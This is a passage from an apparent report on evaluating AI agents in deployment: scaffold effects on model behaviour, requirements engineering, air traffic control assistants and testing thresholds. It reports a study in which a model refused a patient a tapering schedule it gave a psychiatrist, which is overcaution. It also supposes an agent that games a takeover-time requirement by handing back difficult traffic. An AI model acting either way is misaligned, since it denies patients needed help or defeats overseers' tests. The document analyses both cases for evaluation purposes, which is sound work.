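A gap in measurement matters only if the unmeasured property varies. Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether it does on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four scaffolds, for a total of 180 transcripts across the three models. The scaffolds were just different standing instructions. The first set the model up as a plain chatbot, the second told it to clarify the request before answering, and the third told it to propose a plan and wait for approval. The fourth told it to state its confidence and assumptions and to suggest ways of checking the answer.

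In 12 of the 15 prompts, the user had left out something that mattered. The other three were decoys that gave the full context, to show whether a model would follow its instructions mechanically when there was no need. The same two coders received the transcripts in random order with the instructions removed. They scored each from 0 to 2 for specification, steerability and verification support, and where they differed the lower score stood. These are the average scores for verification support on the incomplete prompts, with 12 transcripts in each cell:

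| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With the instruction to support checking, Claude got the maximum score in all 12 transcripts, but GPT-4o's average did not change. Llama scored highest with the plain instructions, although the differences between its scaffolds could be due to chance (p = 0.063). A developer who had seen the instruction work on Claude could not have assumed it would work on another model. This goes further than the case of the two clinics, because here the effect of the scaffold depends on the model.

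Two details weaken the result. The blinding was only partial, because a reply that sets out a plan and asks for approval reveals the instructions that produced it. After their first round, the coders also discussed disputed cases, tightened the definitions and scored the same transcripts again. The published agreement comes from this second round.

GPT-4o's flat score is also hard to reconcile with an example elsewhere in the paper, in which the model, under the scaffold for checking, gives its confidence, lists its assumptions and recommends a blood test to verify its advice. The researchers score this reply 2 and say it is not from the blinded test. If GPT-4o can produce such a reply, its score of 0.33 probably reflects how it responded to the particular prompts and wording used, rather than a fixed limit. GPT-4o is also by far the oldest of the three models.

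The experiment measured features of replies and involved no users, so it does not show whether people would have caught more errors with the extra information. A study by Zhu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they would. In it, 19 students judged whether answers to mathematics problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. In larger tests with other models as the raters, adding well-calibrated statements of confidence did not help either, but adding information from outside the original justification, such as the result of a fact-check, did. On this evidence, a suggested blood test may help a doctor more than the statement of confidence beside it.

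The scoring also does not separate useful advice on checking from clutter, though all such advice takes time to read. Claude averaged 0.75 for verification support on the decoys, which were prompts that already gave full context, almost the same as its 0.79 on the incomplete prompts.

### How much scaffold and context matter

The 180 transcripts show that a scaffold can matter, but the test was too small to show how much it usually does. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. The tasks included calculating risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories and resolving insurance denials through a browser. For each kind of task, they split the average score of model *m* in scaffold *h* on run *σ* into parts:

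y(m, h, σ) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, σ)

Here μ is the overall average, α is how far the model scores above or below that average, and β is the same for the scaffold. The interaction γ is how well a given model suits a given scaffold, and ε is the variation left when the same pair repeats the tasks. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repetition for 18%.

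A buyer therefore learns more from knowing the model than from knowing the scaffold, but much about the agent's behaviour remains uncertain. In the browser tasks, for instance, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 26% of the time in one scaffold and 3% or less in each of the other four. The share for repetition also means that f returns a range of behaviours even when M, S and C are all fixed, and one run is a sample from that range.

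These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers compare. On tasks that required searching patient histories, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model with all five models included, but 1.45 times as much with only Wang and colleagues' three main models. A buyer choosing among similar models has more reason to worry about the scaffold.

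Scaffolds can have small average effects on safety test scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, analysed 60,112 responses from six models, each tested directly and in three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds changed the overall safety score by less than one percentage point. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. This scaffold splits a question into parts, has the model answer them separately and then combines the answers. Some of the drop may come from the test format, since the split questions usually lost their multiple-choice options.

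Large changes in opposite directions offset each other in the averages. One benchmark measures how often a model resists agreeing with a user's stated opinion. Tested directly, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 49% of the time and Llama 4 only 11%. In the scaffold that splits questions, the figures were 32% and 30%. Someone who chose Opus for its independence would have lost nearly all of that advantage in this scaffold.

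Researchers disagree about how often such reversals happen. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on long research and development tasks and found the same ranking in all three scaffold settings. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 combinations of model and scaffold across several benchmarks, found that rankings change with the setting. A stable ranking would help a buyer choose between models, but it would not show that the top model meets a requirement, because changing the scaffold can move every model above or below the threshold without changing their order.

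All these experiments vary S. The 180-transcript test held C roughly constant, so it compared prompts, not workplaces. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) provides some evidence about users. It gave models the same clinical problems in two versions, one written as a patient's question and one as a consultation from a doctor. In one case, a patient who has taken a high dose of a tranquilliser for three years has ten days of pills left and can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded replies, although it warned of the danger and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule in all five.

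All five models that Gringras could compare left out more when answering patients than when answering doctors. The average gap was 0.38 on a five-point scale of harm from omission, or 0.22 when scored by a second automated judge. The patient and doctor versions of the cases differed in wording and some clinical details, so the gap does not measure the effect of the user's identity alone. Gringras also wrote the cases so that caution would conflict with helpfulness. Even so, a hospital that had tested a model only with questions from its doctors would have learned little about how it answers patients. A response-level test can include both groups, provided the tester knows who will be asking.

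### What a model test can still show

Vishwarupe and colleagues show that model results are insufficient on their own, but they say that these results remain useful for what they measure.

Tests of the model alone can sometimes rule an agent out. If a model takes a minute to produce any reply on the available hardware, it cannot do a job that allows ten seconds, whatever the prompt. A low score is a weaker reason to reject an agent, because a scaffold may make up for the weakness. Claude, for example, scored 0.42 on verification support by itself and 2.00 with a scaffold.

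That jump also conflicts with a rule in the paper's appendix, where Vishwarupe and colleagues say that evidence at one level is enough for a claim at that level but gives "only an upper bound" for claims at any higher level. If this means that a system in use can do no better than its model did in testing, their own experiment contradicts it. The rule makes sense only as a limit on how much lower-level evidence should raise confidence in a higher-level claim.

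A model's test results can carry over to deployment in full. The argument that such tests are insufficient applies to a given property only if the same model behaves differently on that property in at least two deployments. If a property holds under every scaffold and context that an organisation might use, testing it under one combination is enough. However, showing that a property is this stable requires varying the scaffold and context, not just running a longer test under one set of conditions.

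An organisation can reach the same end by freezing the versions of the model and scaffold, limiting the agent to certain tasks and staff, and testing that configuration. Step 2 of the argument then no longer applies, because S and C are fixed. The result holds only until the model, scaffold, tasks or staff change.

### Objections

One of the four objections Vishwarupe and colleagues answer is that only model tests scale. Laboratories can run the same questions on every new model and compare the scores, but if every deployment is unique, they cannot compare the results of deployment tests. The researchers reply that the field has favoured comparability over validity, and that testers could have both by using a fixed set of standard scaffolds.

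The reply is partly right. The thousands of automated runs in *MedicalHarness* and *Safety Under Scaffolding* show that models can be tested across scaffolds at scale. But standard scaffolds may suit some models better than others, and results depend heavily on how well testers connect the scaffolds to the task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Tests with real staff also remain slow and expensive, even with standard scaffolds.

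A second objection is that companies already evaluate deployed systems through telemetry, the automatic records of how people use them. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that clicks, speed, retention and task completion show whether a system serves the company that deployed it, but not whether users can check its output or who has to correct its mistakes. This reply holds for those measures but not for all operational records. A hospital's log of medication errors, for example, bears directly on a requirement. But such a log provides evidence about an agent only after it has started work, and an air traffic organisation needs evidence before then.

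Critics may also say that ten benchmarks are too few. The five that the researchers added showed the same pattern, but the researchers chose those too, so the audit better supports a claim about prominent benchmarks than one about all benchmarks. A counterexample would not refute the main argument, because even a benchmark that measured verification support perfectly under one scaffold would not show what happens under another.

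The last objection is that the dimensions come from research on human-computer interaction, so the audit was bound to find interaction neglected. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that their list is neither neutral nor complete, and that a list drawn from machine-learning safety would have produced a different audit. They add that several of their dimensions match concerns in that field. For instance, verification support resembles scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. A more serious limitation for an agent at work is that the list is the same for every setting, so it leaves out requirements specific to particular jobs, such as keeping aircraft apart or giving the right dose.

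### Alignment profiles

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an *alignment profile* instead of a single score. The profile is a short report with six entries that states what the evidence covers, and "Not measured" is an acceptable entry. The table below shows their template filled in for Hawk, one of the two prototype air traffic agents that Carvell and colleagues tested, as it stood in August 2025.

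| Entry | Hawk |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | An agent working alone in a simulator, which is short of deployment |
| Model-level evidence | None. Hawk has no trained model and follows rules that its developers wrote with the help of controllers and instructors |
| Interactional evidence | Not measured: whether a controller could redirect Hawk, check its plans or take over from it. Workflow realism: partial, since instructors graded it against objectives for human trainees |
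| Scaffold | Instructions go to the aircraft through software and not by radio. The developers revised Hawk's rules after its first assessment in January 2025 |
| Deployment context | Simulated: a fictional sector, three 30-minute exercises that the agent had not seen, and transfers agreed in advance. An instructor watched but did not share the work |
| Scope of the claim | In these exercises, this version was satisfactory for controlling, planning and coordination, and unsatisfactory for safety. The evidence does not cover radio communication, human factors, live traffic or teamwork |

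The profile makes it hard to mistake three satisfactory grades for a claim that Hawk could share a sector with a controller. But the template has no entry for the requirements of the setting, so Hawk's grades, the most important result, can be recorded only under the scope of the claim. An organisation assessing sociotechnical alignment would need to add each requirement, with its threshold and the result.

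The template lets a developer write "not measured" wherever a result would be embarrassing. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and expect reviewers to notice when someone claims alignment in deployment but leaves every interactional property unmeasured.

The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter document. The document covers one deployed system, including its model version, scaffold, tools and access rights. In it, the institution has to state the degree of autonomy, domain, kinds of action and controls for which it claims the system works reliably. Each part of the claim implies a test that the system could fail. For example, if the agent is supposed to wait for human approval, logs showing that staff approve everything by reflex would refute the claim.

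As on the NATS course, a good average cannot make up for a failure. A system that fails a safety standard gets no profile, so Hawk would not have received one. Each profile has an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it early, such as a new model or wider access. Hsu and colleagues also distinguish between what an institution asserts, what it has tested in its own environment and what an independent assessor has confirmed. An alignment profile does not show these differences, so a reader cannot tell from its six entries whether the developer or somebody else did the testing.

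## Turning operator needs and institutional rules into testable requirements

An alignment profile would be more useful if it listed the requirements of the setting, but someone has to write them first. Controllers say they need to be able to take back control of the sector, and legislators ask for "effective" human oversight. A tester cannot measure either as stated. Software engineers have a method for turning such statements into tests, which begins by separating what should happen in the world from what a machine can do by itself.

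### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out this distinction in the 1990s. A requirement is about the environment, the part of the world that people want the machine to change. Zave writes that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing". Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, describes a specification as a restricted requirement that lets a programmer build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. A specification can therefore refer only to things that the machine can sense or control.

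Something has to connect the two. A *domain assumption* is a belief about the setting that must be true if an agent that meets its specification is also to meet the requirement. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, writes the relation as

{SPEC, ASM, DOM} ⊨ Req

SPEC is the specification. ASM contains domain assumptions about how people and equipment behave, and DOM contains domain assumptions about fixed properties of the world, such as physical laws. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", so the requirement holds whenever everything on the left is true. The statements on the left must also be consistent, because contradictory statements entail anything.

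His example is a car that releases its own handbrake. The requirement is that the brake releases when the driver wants to start. The software cannot detect what the driver wants, but it can detect engine speed, so it is specified to release the brake when engine speed rises. This works only if engine speed rises when the driver presses the accelerator and at no other time. On a hot day the air conditioning also raises engine speed, so the handbrake releases on a parked car even though the software meets its specification.

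Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about what people will do *expectations*. The machine cannot enforce them, so the organisation must enforce them through training or written procedures.

An agent can also undermine the assumptions it depends on. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, report that British controllers must control for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation to work a particular sector. Any plan for a controller to take over from an agent assumes that the controller has had enough recent practice. If the agent does most of the controlling, the person watching it gets less practice, so this assumption could gradually become false even while the agent meets its specification every day.

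### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. An airliner slows down partly by reversing its engine thrust and raising spoilers, which are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Both are dangerous in flight, so the designers locked them until sensors registered a landing. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

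- Reverse thrust needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs.
- The spoilers needed either the same compression or wheels turning faster than 72 knots on both legs.

The crew expected sudden changes of wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than normal and banked slightly to the right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The sensors did not register the left leg until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Meanwhile, the pilots tried the wheel brakes and selected full reverse thrust, but could not override the lock. The wheel brakes, which depended on a separate wheel-speed condition, began to work about four seconds after the left leg registered. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

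According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from a software engineering textbook, the braking software had operated according to its specification. The fault was in an assumption that joined two claims:

1. If the sensors register a landing, the aircraft is on the ground.
2. If the aircraft is on the ground, the sensors register a landing.

The first claim, which prevents reverse thrust in flight, held. The second was false for nine seconds. A tester could not have found this by feeding simulated sensor signals to the software, because the error was in how the signals related to the runway.

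Van Lamsweerde gives a simpler version, in which the designers assumed that the wheels turn whenever the aircraft is moving on the runway. This is false when tyres aquaplane, or slide on a film of water. But the investigators found that the uncompressed left landing gear leg mattered too, so correcting only the assumption about the wheels would have left reverse thrust locked.

The accident also had causes outside the braking system. The investigators attributed it to the crew's decisions, including landing with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and said the aircraft's design had affected what the crew could do. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) add the embankment and the runway surface, which the official list of causes omits.

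The investigators also asked the manufacturer to consider an emergency way to use the spoilers and reverse thrust even when the conditions were not met. This recommendation applies to AI agents too, because designers will never find every false assumption, and operators who can see that one has failed need a way to act on it.

Designers can still look for false assumptions in advance. In what van Lamsweerde calls obstacle analysis, they negate an assumption, ask what could make the negation true, and repeat the question for each cause until experts can judge how likely it is. For example, designers might assume that pilots follow every clearance an agent gives. A pilot might not follow one because another transmission blocked the call, the pilot misheard the level, or the aircraft was too heavy to climb at the required rate. All of these are plausible, so the agent needs a further requirement,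 such as detecting within a set time that an aircraft has not followed its clearance.

### Finding out what operators need

Human factors specialists distinguish work as written in manuals and procedures from work as done, which they have to observe. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, call the work they observed in British air traffic control "lived work". They watched controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

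One of the controllers' tools warns them when it predicts that aircraft will come too close together. One controller said that when planning a climb, at least half of the potential conflicts the tool showed "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding them out. Another, who had learned which situations called for caution, thought that a tool was right about 90% of the time. Both figures are impressions rather than measurements. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that controllers learn where a tool is reliable and where it isn't, partly by swapping tips with colleagues, rather than simply trusting or distrusting it.

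The study suggests a requirement that controllers be able to recognise when the agent is likely to be wrong, in addition to the requirement to minimise false warnings that a developer might write from the manual alone. An agent that gets 10% of its decisions wrong, with all the errors near thunderstorms, may be easier to work with than one that gets 5% wrong at random. A tester could show controllers some of the agent's proposals and measure whether they check the wrong ones more often than the right ones.

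Controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and different watches use the same tools and airspace in different ways, so a developer who observed only one watch might mistake its habits for a general need. Procter and Rouncefield also found that controllers take shortcuts with colleagues they know well, but make their intentions more explicit with people they don't. Every controller will be unfamiliar with a new agent, which is a reason to require explicit coordination at first.

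The controllers in the study were using existing tools, so observing them may also miss needs that a new agent would create. *Work domain analysis*, which grew out of Jens Rasmussen's research on industrial control rooms in Denmark, is one way to anticipate those needs. The analyst maps the constraints on the work, from its purposes at the top to its equipment at the bottom, and asks what each item is for and what it depends on.

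In an air traffic sector, the purposes are safety, order and speed. They depend on functions such as resolving conflicts and coordinating with neighbours, which in turn depend on radar, radio and airspace. Only one person can speak on a radio frequency at a time, so an agent that saved fuel by ordering many small turns would take radio time that the controller might need for an urgent instruction. An observer might miss this problem today because controllers already try to limit clearances. The analysis reveals it and leads to a requirement, such as a maximum number of clearances per aircraft.

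### Observable, predictable and directable

Whatever the job, people who work with an agent tend to need three things from it. Matthew Johnson and colleagues set them out in 2014 in an approach called coactive design:

- *observability*: the operator can see what the agent is doing and what information it is using;
- *predictability*: the operator can anticipate what the agent will do well enough to plan around it;
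- *directability*: the operator can change what the agent does.

None of these makes up for the lack of another. The pilots at Warsaw could feel that the aircraft wasn't braking, but they could not make it brake. A controller with an excellent display and no veto would be in the same position.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for designing machines that work with people. For example, a display should show current data in the context of past data and future expectations. The rules came from a review of 120 articles and were revised after trials with eight practitioners and then another thirteen. In the second trial, the practitioners rated how well a design followed each rule, from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied).

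Such ratings can expose a bad design before anyone sets up a full simulator trial. But they record a specialist's opinion of an interface, and a busy controller may miss what the specialist noticed. A tester could measure predictability directly by pausing a simulation, asking the controller which aircraft the agent will instruct next, and comparing the answer with what the agent does.

The three needs are also too broad to serve as requirements. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) lists 165 requirements in eight areas, from design to the readiness of the organisation. Project teams applied them to three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower. The tower assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them, so its designers have to decide how much time the controller gets to do so.

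### CODA: from controllers' remarks to requirements

The European research project CODA designed a prototype digital assistant that takes over routine tasks from controllers of high-altitude traffic. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes how the designers derived the assistant's requirements from three workshops.

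They began by limiting what controllers could delegate. A task qualifies only if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It does not create, change or replace a clearance that affects separation or safety.
2. It has no direct and immediate effect on the distance between aircraft.
3. It has limited duration and consequences.
4. The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
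5. Nothing in the traffic, coordination or communication at that moment makes delegation ambiguous.

Whether CODA may help with an action can therefore change from one moment to the next. It may help with a speed change that smooths traffic flow, but the controller handles a speed change that keeps two aircraft apart.

CODA has three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it recommends taking over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes over the task after notifying the controller, who can veto the change. The table lists some of the controllers' remarks and the requirements the designers drew from them. The last column gives a possible test for each requirement.

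| Controllers' remark | Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| "you cannot see what CODA is doing" | Show what the assistant will change, and when | Ask controllers to name the next action |
| Five seconds for a veto is "much too short" | A longer or adjustable veto period, and a right to reclaim the task until execution starts | Insert unwanted actions in heavy traffic and count how many controllers stop |
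| Changes of mode affect plans about five minutes ahead | Preview changes several minutes in advance | Compare previewed changes with actual ones |
| A CODA symbol should mark each value it has changed | Show on the display which changes came from the assistant | Ask a controller who has just arrived to pick them out |
| "You don't want to lose time by checking" | Introduce the assistant in stages and evaluate it under high workload | Compare time spent checking with time saved |

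This evidence comes from only eight expert controllers across the three workshops, all instructors at the same French school. The criticism of the five-second veto came from a session with two of them, where the feedback was that 10 seconds would be better and 15 better still. This establishes that five seconds is a poor choice, but whether 15 is enough depends on how long a busy controller takes to notice the message, which a simulator trial could measure. Veyrié and colleagues present their results as design requirements and do not claim that CODA improves performance.

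Their rule for changing modes shows why someone should compare a specification with its purpose. CODA scores three things from 1 (low) to 3 (high): traffic, task load and the controller's mental strain, which it estimates from physiological and behavioural signals. Each score combines the present value with a short-term prediction:

S = w₁ × (current value) + w₂ × (predicted value), where w₁ + w₂ = 1

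CODA then takes the highest of the three scores. If that score stays above a threshold for long enough, CODA moves up one mode. It can enter Proactive-Strong only when the estimate of mental strain is reliable.

Elsewhere, Veyrié and colleagues write that high strain can support a move to a more active mode when traffic or task load is also demanding. The formula has no such condition. If traffic and task load both score 1 and strain scores 3, the highest score is 3, the same as in a sector full of traffic. CODA could therefore enter its most active mode in a quiet sector, which is not what the text describes, although it might suit an exhausted controller. A tester who checked the software against the formula would pass it, and would find the discrepancy only by comparing the formula with the designers' stated intention.

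### Where institutional requirements come from

Institutional requirements come from laws, regulators, an employer's procedures and the risk of being sued. They range from broad principles, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, to exact instructions. Article 14 of the Act requires developers of systems that it classes as high-risk to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

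Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for the standalone uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that Annex I covers.

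A system already in use before its date can avoid these duties for a time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that any significant change to the system's design after that date makes the full duties apply. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, so an organisation will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change.

The Act also treats industries differently. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of electricity, so it can cover an agent that helps run a power grid. Aviation and railways have their own safety laws, and the Act instead requires the EU to take the Act's technical requirements into account when making rules under those laws. Articles 14 and 26 therefore do not directly bind an air traffic organisation, and NATS is also outside the EU.

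For aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in a 2024 concept paper. As Kirwan summarises it, EASA distinguishes six levels of AI:

| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| 1A | Machine-learning support |
| 1B | Assists the operator's thinking |
| 2A | Completes tasks when the operator asks |
| 2B | Works with the operator, takes the initiative and can negotiate |
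| 3A | Runs the operation while a human oversees it and can intervene |
| 3B | Runs the operation with no possibility of human intervention |

The level affects which requirements make sense. For example, a time limit for taking over is essential at level 3A but meaningless at 3B. Veyrié and colleagues describe CODA as an early exploration of the issues at level 2B, not a mature 2B system.

Liability can create requirements that no regulator has written. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a court may presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. Developers therefore have a reason to keep records of what their agents did.

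The AI Act does not specify how quickly an operator must be able to stop a system. Data Protection Report notes that the later dates give standards bodies time to publish standards on how to comply, and that developers who follow them will benefit from a presumption of conformity. But a general standard is unlikely to specify how many seconds a controller needs in a particular sector, so the employer has to work that out, much as NATS turns regulations for trainees into skills that an instructor can observe.

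### Turning a rule into a pass or a fail

Some rules are easy to test. In τ-bench, one of the benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited, an agent serves a simulated airline or retail customer and has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. One airline rule forbids changes to basic economy flights, so a task can have the customer ask for such a change. The benchmark then compares the final database with the one that correct service would have produced, and the agent fails if it has changed the flight.

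This check covers only the outcome. The airline's policy also requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it changes a booking. An agent that makes the right change without asking produces the same final database, so it can still pass. To test the confirmation rule, someone would have to examine the conversation. Outcome checks have the same limit in air traffic control, where two aircraft may stay apart even though the controller took a risk.

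A single success also says little about reliability. τ-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance of completing the same task in *k* separate trials out of *k*, averaged over all tasks:

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

Here pᵢ is the agent's chance of completing task *i* in a single attempt. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Two agents with the same 90% average can have very different values of pass^8. Suppose the first succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while the second always completes nine kinds of task out of ten and never completes the tenth. The first has a pass^8 of 43% and the second 90%. An employer could make the second agent reliable by giving the tenth kind of task to a person. This would not work for the first agent, because it might fail at any task. If eight customers each bring a random task, however, either agent has only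 a 43% chance of serving all of them correctly.

Scores have risen quickly. When τ-bench appeared in 2024, an agent built on GPT-4o had a pass^8 below 25% on retail tasks. Its successor, τ²-bench, added telephone support tasks in which the customer must also take actions, such as changing a setting. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 completed 98.7% of these tasks. At that rate, an agent serving 50 random customers would still have a nearly 50% chance of failing at least one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the failure, since a wrong phone setting is easier to correct than a wrong dose of medicine.

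### From a sentence to a test

A controller's need is usually harder to test than an airline's refund policy. A developer could satisfy the requirement "The controller must be able to take the sector back" with a button, but understanding the traffic takes the controller much longer than pressing it. The controller needs aircraft to stay safe during and after the transfer.

The time limit should come from the traffic. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, describe a useful quantity from the control of power grids, the *last time to decide*:

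last time to decide = deadline − time the action needs to take effect

If a power line is overloaded, for example, the operator must act early enough to relieve it before it heats up and disconnects automatically.

Suppose that an air traffic agent's clearances will keep all aircraft apart for at least 180 seconds without further instructions. Suppose also that a new turn needs 60 seconds for the radio call, the pilot's reply and the manoeuvre. The controller's last time to decide is then 120 seconds after taking over, and a limit of 90 seconds leaves a margin of 30. The limit depends on the agent as well as the controller. If the agent's clearances were safe for only 100 seconds, the controller would have 40 seconds at most. The full requirement might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

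| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The agent is controlling up to 12 aircraft, and the controller has to take over without warning |
| Measure | Time until the controller gives a first clearance that an instructor judges correct, and separation over the next 10 minutes |
| Threshold | No more than 90 seconds, with no loss of separation |
| Confidence level | 95% confidence that at least 95% of takeovers meet the threshold |
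| Owner | The unit's operations manager, who approves changes and orders new tests |
| Domain assumptions | The controller is validated for the sector and in practice, and the radar and radio work |

The confidence level determines how many trials the unit needs. If only 95% of takeovers met the threshold, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 successful takeovers in a row are enough. If one takeover fails, the unit needs 93 trials in total.

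This calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three controllers who repeated the same exercise about 20 times each would learn what was coming, so their 59 successes would be much weaker evidence. The unit should use many controllers from different watches, vary the traffic and make the moment of takeover hard to guess. A 95% success rate may also leave far too much residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) if the failed takeovers end in danger.

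The entry for an owner is easy to overlook. Traffic grows, developers update agents, and units redraw airspace. Unless a named person has to decide whether such a change requires new tests, the old result may stay in the file long after it stops being true.

Mussi and colleagues studied power grids, railways and air traffic with the companies that run them, and found that operators in all three balance conflicting goals under time pressure. The same template can therefore serve all three, but the measures will differ. For a grid, they might include overloads and how often operators have to order emergency changes at power stations. Railway measures would cover the punctuality of different trains and how far a delay spreads. For an assistant that helps supervisors split and merge air traffic sectors, the measures might be controllers' workload, flight time and fuel use.

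### Minimum standards and trade-offs

Once an agent has results for several requirements, it is tempting to average them. Suppose two agents receive these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Requirement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Coordination | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Efficiency | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Takeover | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If every requirement has a mandatory minimum of 0.7, only Agent B passes. The average hides this because Agent A's efficiency makes up for a dangerous takeover. Giving takeover more weight would lower Agent A's average, but a high enough score elsewhere could still compensate.

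The remedy is to separate mandatory requirements from tradable ones. An agent must meet every mandatory requirement before the organisation weighs up the rest. Air traffic controllers already think this way. Procter and Rouncefield report that controllers put safety first, and aim for few instructions and quick passage only once safety is assured. Those last two goals are tradable, since a controller may reasonably give an extra instruction to save an aircraft five minutes.

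Making every requirement mandatory, however, would make a good agent more likely to fail because of test error. Suppose an agent meets all 20 mandatory requirements, but each test has a 2% chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the agent has only a 67% chance of passing all 20 tests. Testers can reduce these errors by running more trials, but it is also sensible to keep the mandatory list short, with only requirements whose failure nothing else could make up for.

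### Who settles a conflict

Some apparent conflicts are disagreements about facts. Van Lamsweerde points out that people can negotiate over statements of what should happen, but not over statements of what is true. If a manager thinks five seconds is long enough for a veto and the controllers disagree, they should run a trial rather than compromise on eight seconds, which has no particular merit.

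Other conflicts are about what people want, such as how far controllers may depart from the standard procedure in a storm. Neither the employer nor the controllers can waive the law or a regulator's rules. Within those limits, the employer is accountable for the procedure and should settle it with the controllers before the agent goes into service. During a shift there is no time for this, and someone must make the final decision. In the power grids that Mussi and colleagues describe, operational rules designate a lead operator in advance. In air traffic management, one person, either a supervisor or a controller, typically decides.

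The developer should not settle such conflicts alone, but can easily do so by accident. The thresholds in CODA's software determine when the assistant may take a task without asking, so whoever sets them is deciding how much authority the assistant has. To inform that choice, the project collected 215 judgements from expert controllers, project partners and students about when the assistant should do more or less. Veyrié and colleagues treat these judgements as preliminary and rely mainly on the controllers' workshops to determine what is acceptable in practice.

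Monitoring operators creates a harder conflict. Controllers in the CODA workshops wanted a simple fatigue warning, with details on request, and suggested alerting a supervisor if someone was overloaded. An employer might also want to keep the data to plan shifts or judge performance. Controllers who feared this could reasonably object to wearing the sensors. CODA would then have to rely on traffic and task load alone, and could not enter Proactive-Strong. The employer and staff need to agree on who can see the data, and for what purpose, before anybody relies on it.

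### Incomplete requirements and gaming

Written requirements will always leave something out, and a developer can meet their wording while defeating their purpose. An agent could satisfy the 90-second limit for taking over a sector by handing the sector back whenever traffic began to build up, while the controller could still take over easily. The controller would then get all the most difficult traffic. Training that rewarded fast takeovers could produce this behavior without anyone planning it. The cuttermen who left coal for the next shift had a similar incentive, because their employer paid them by the yard.

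Testers can make such behaviour easier to catch by adding a measure that gets worse when it occurs, in this case a count of how often the agent hands back the sector without a request. They can also withhold some test exercises from the developer and compare the results with what happens in daily work. If controllers complain about an agent that passes every test, the organisation should investigate the requirements as well as the complaints.

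The method includes validation and revision because the assumptions behind a requirement may be wrong. If the organisation has recorded which assumptions support which requirements, it can trace what a wrong assumption affects. For instance, if it learns that controllers are getting too little practice, it knows that its takeover results are no longer reliable.

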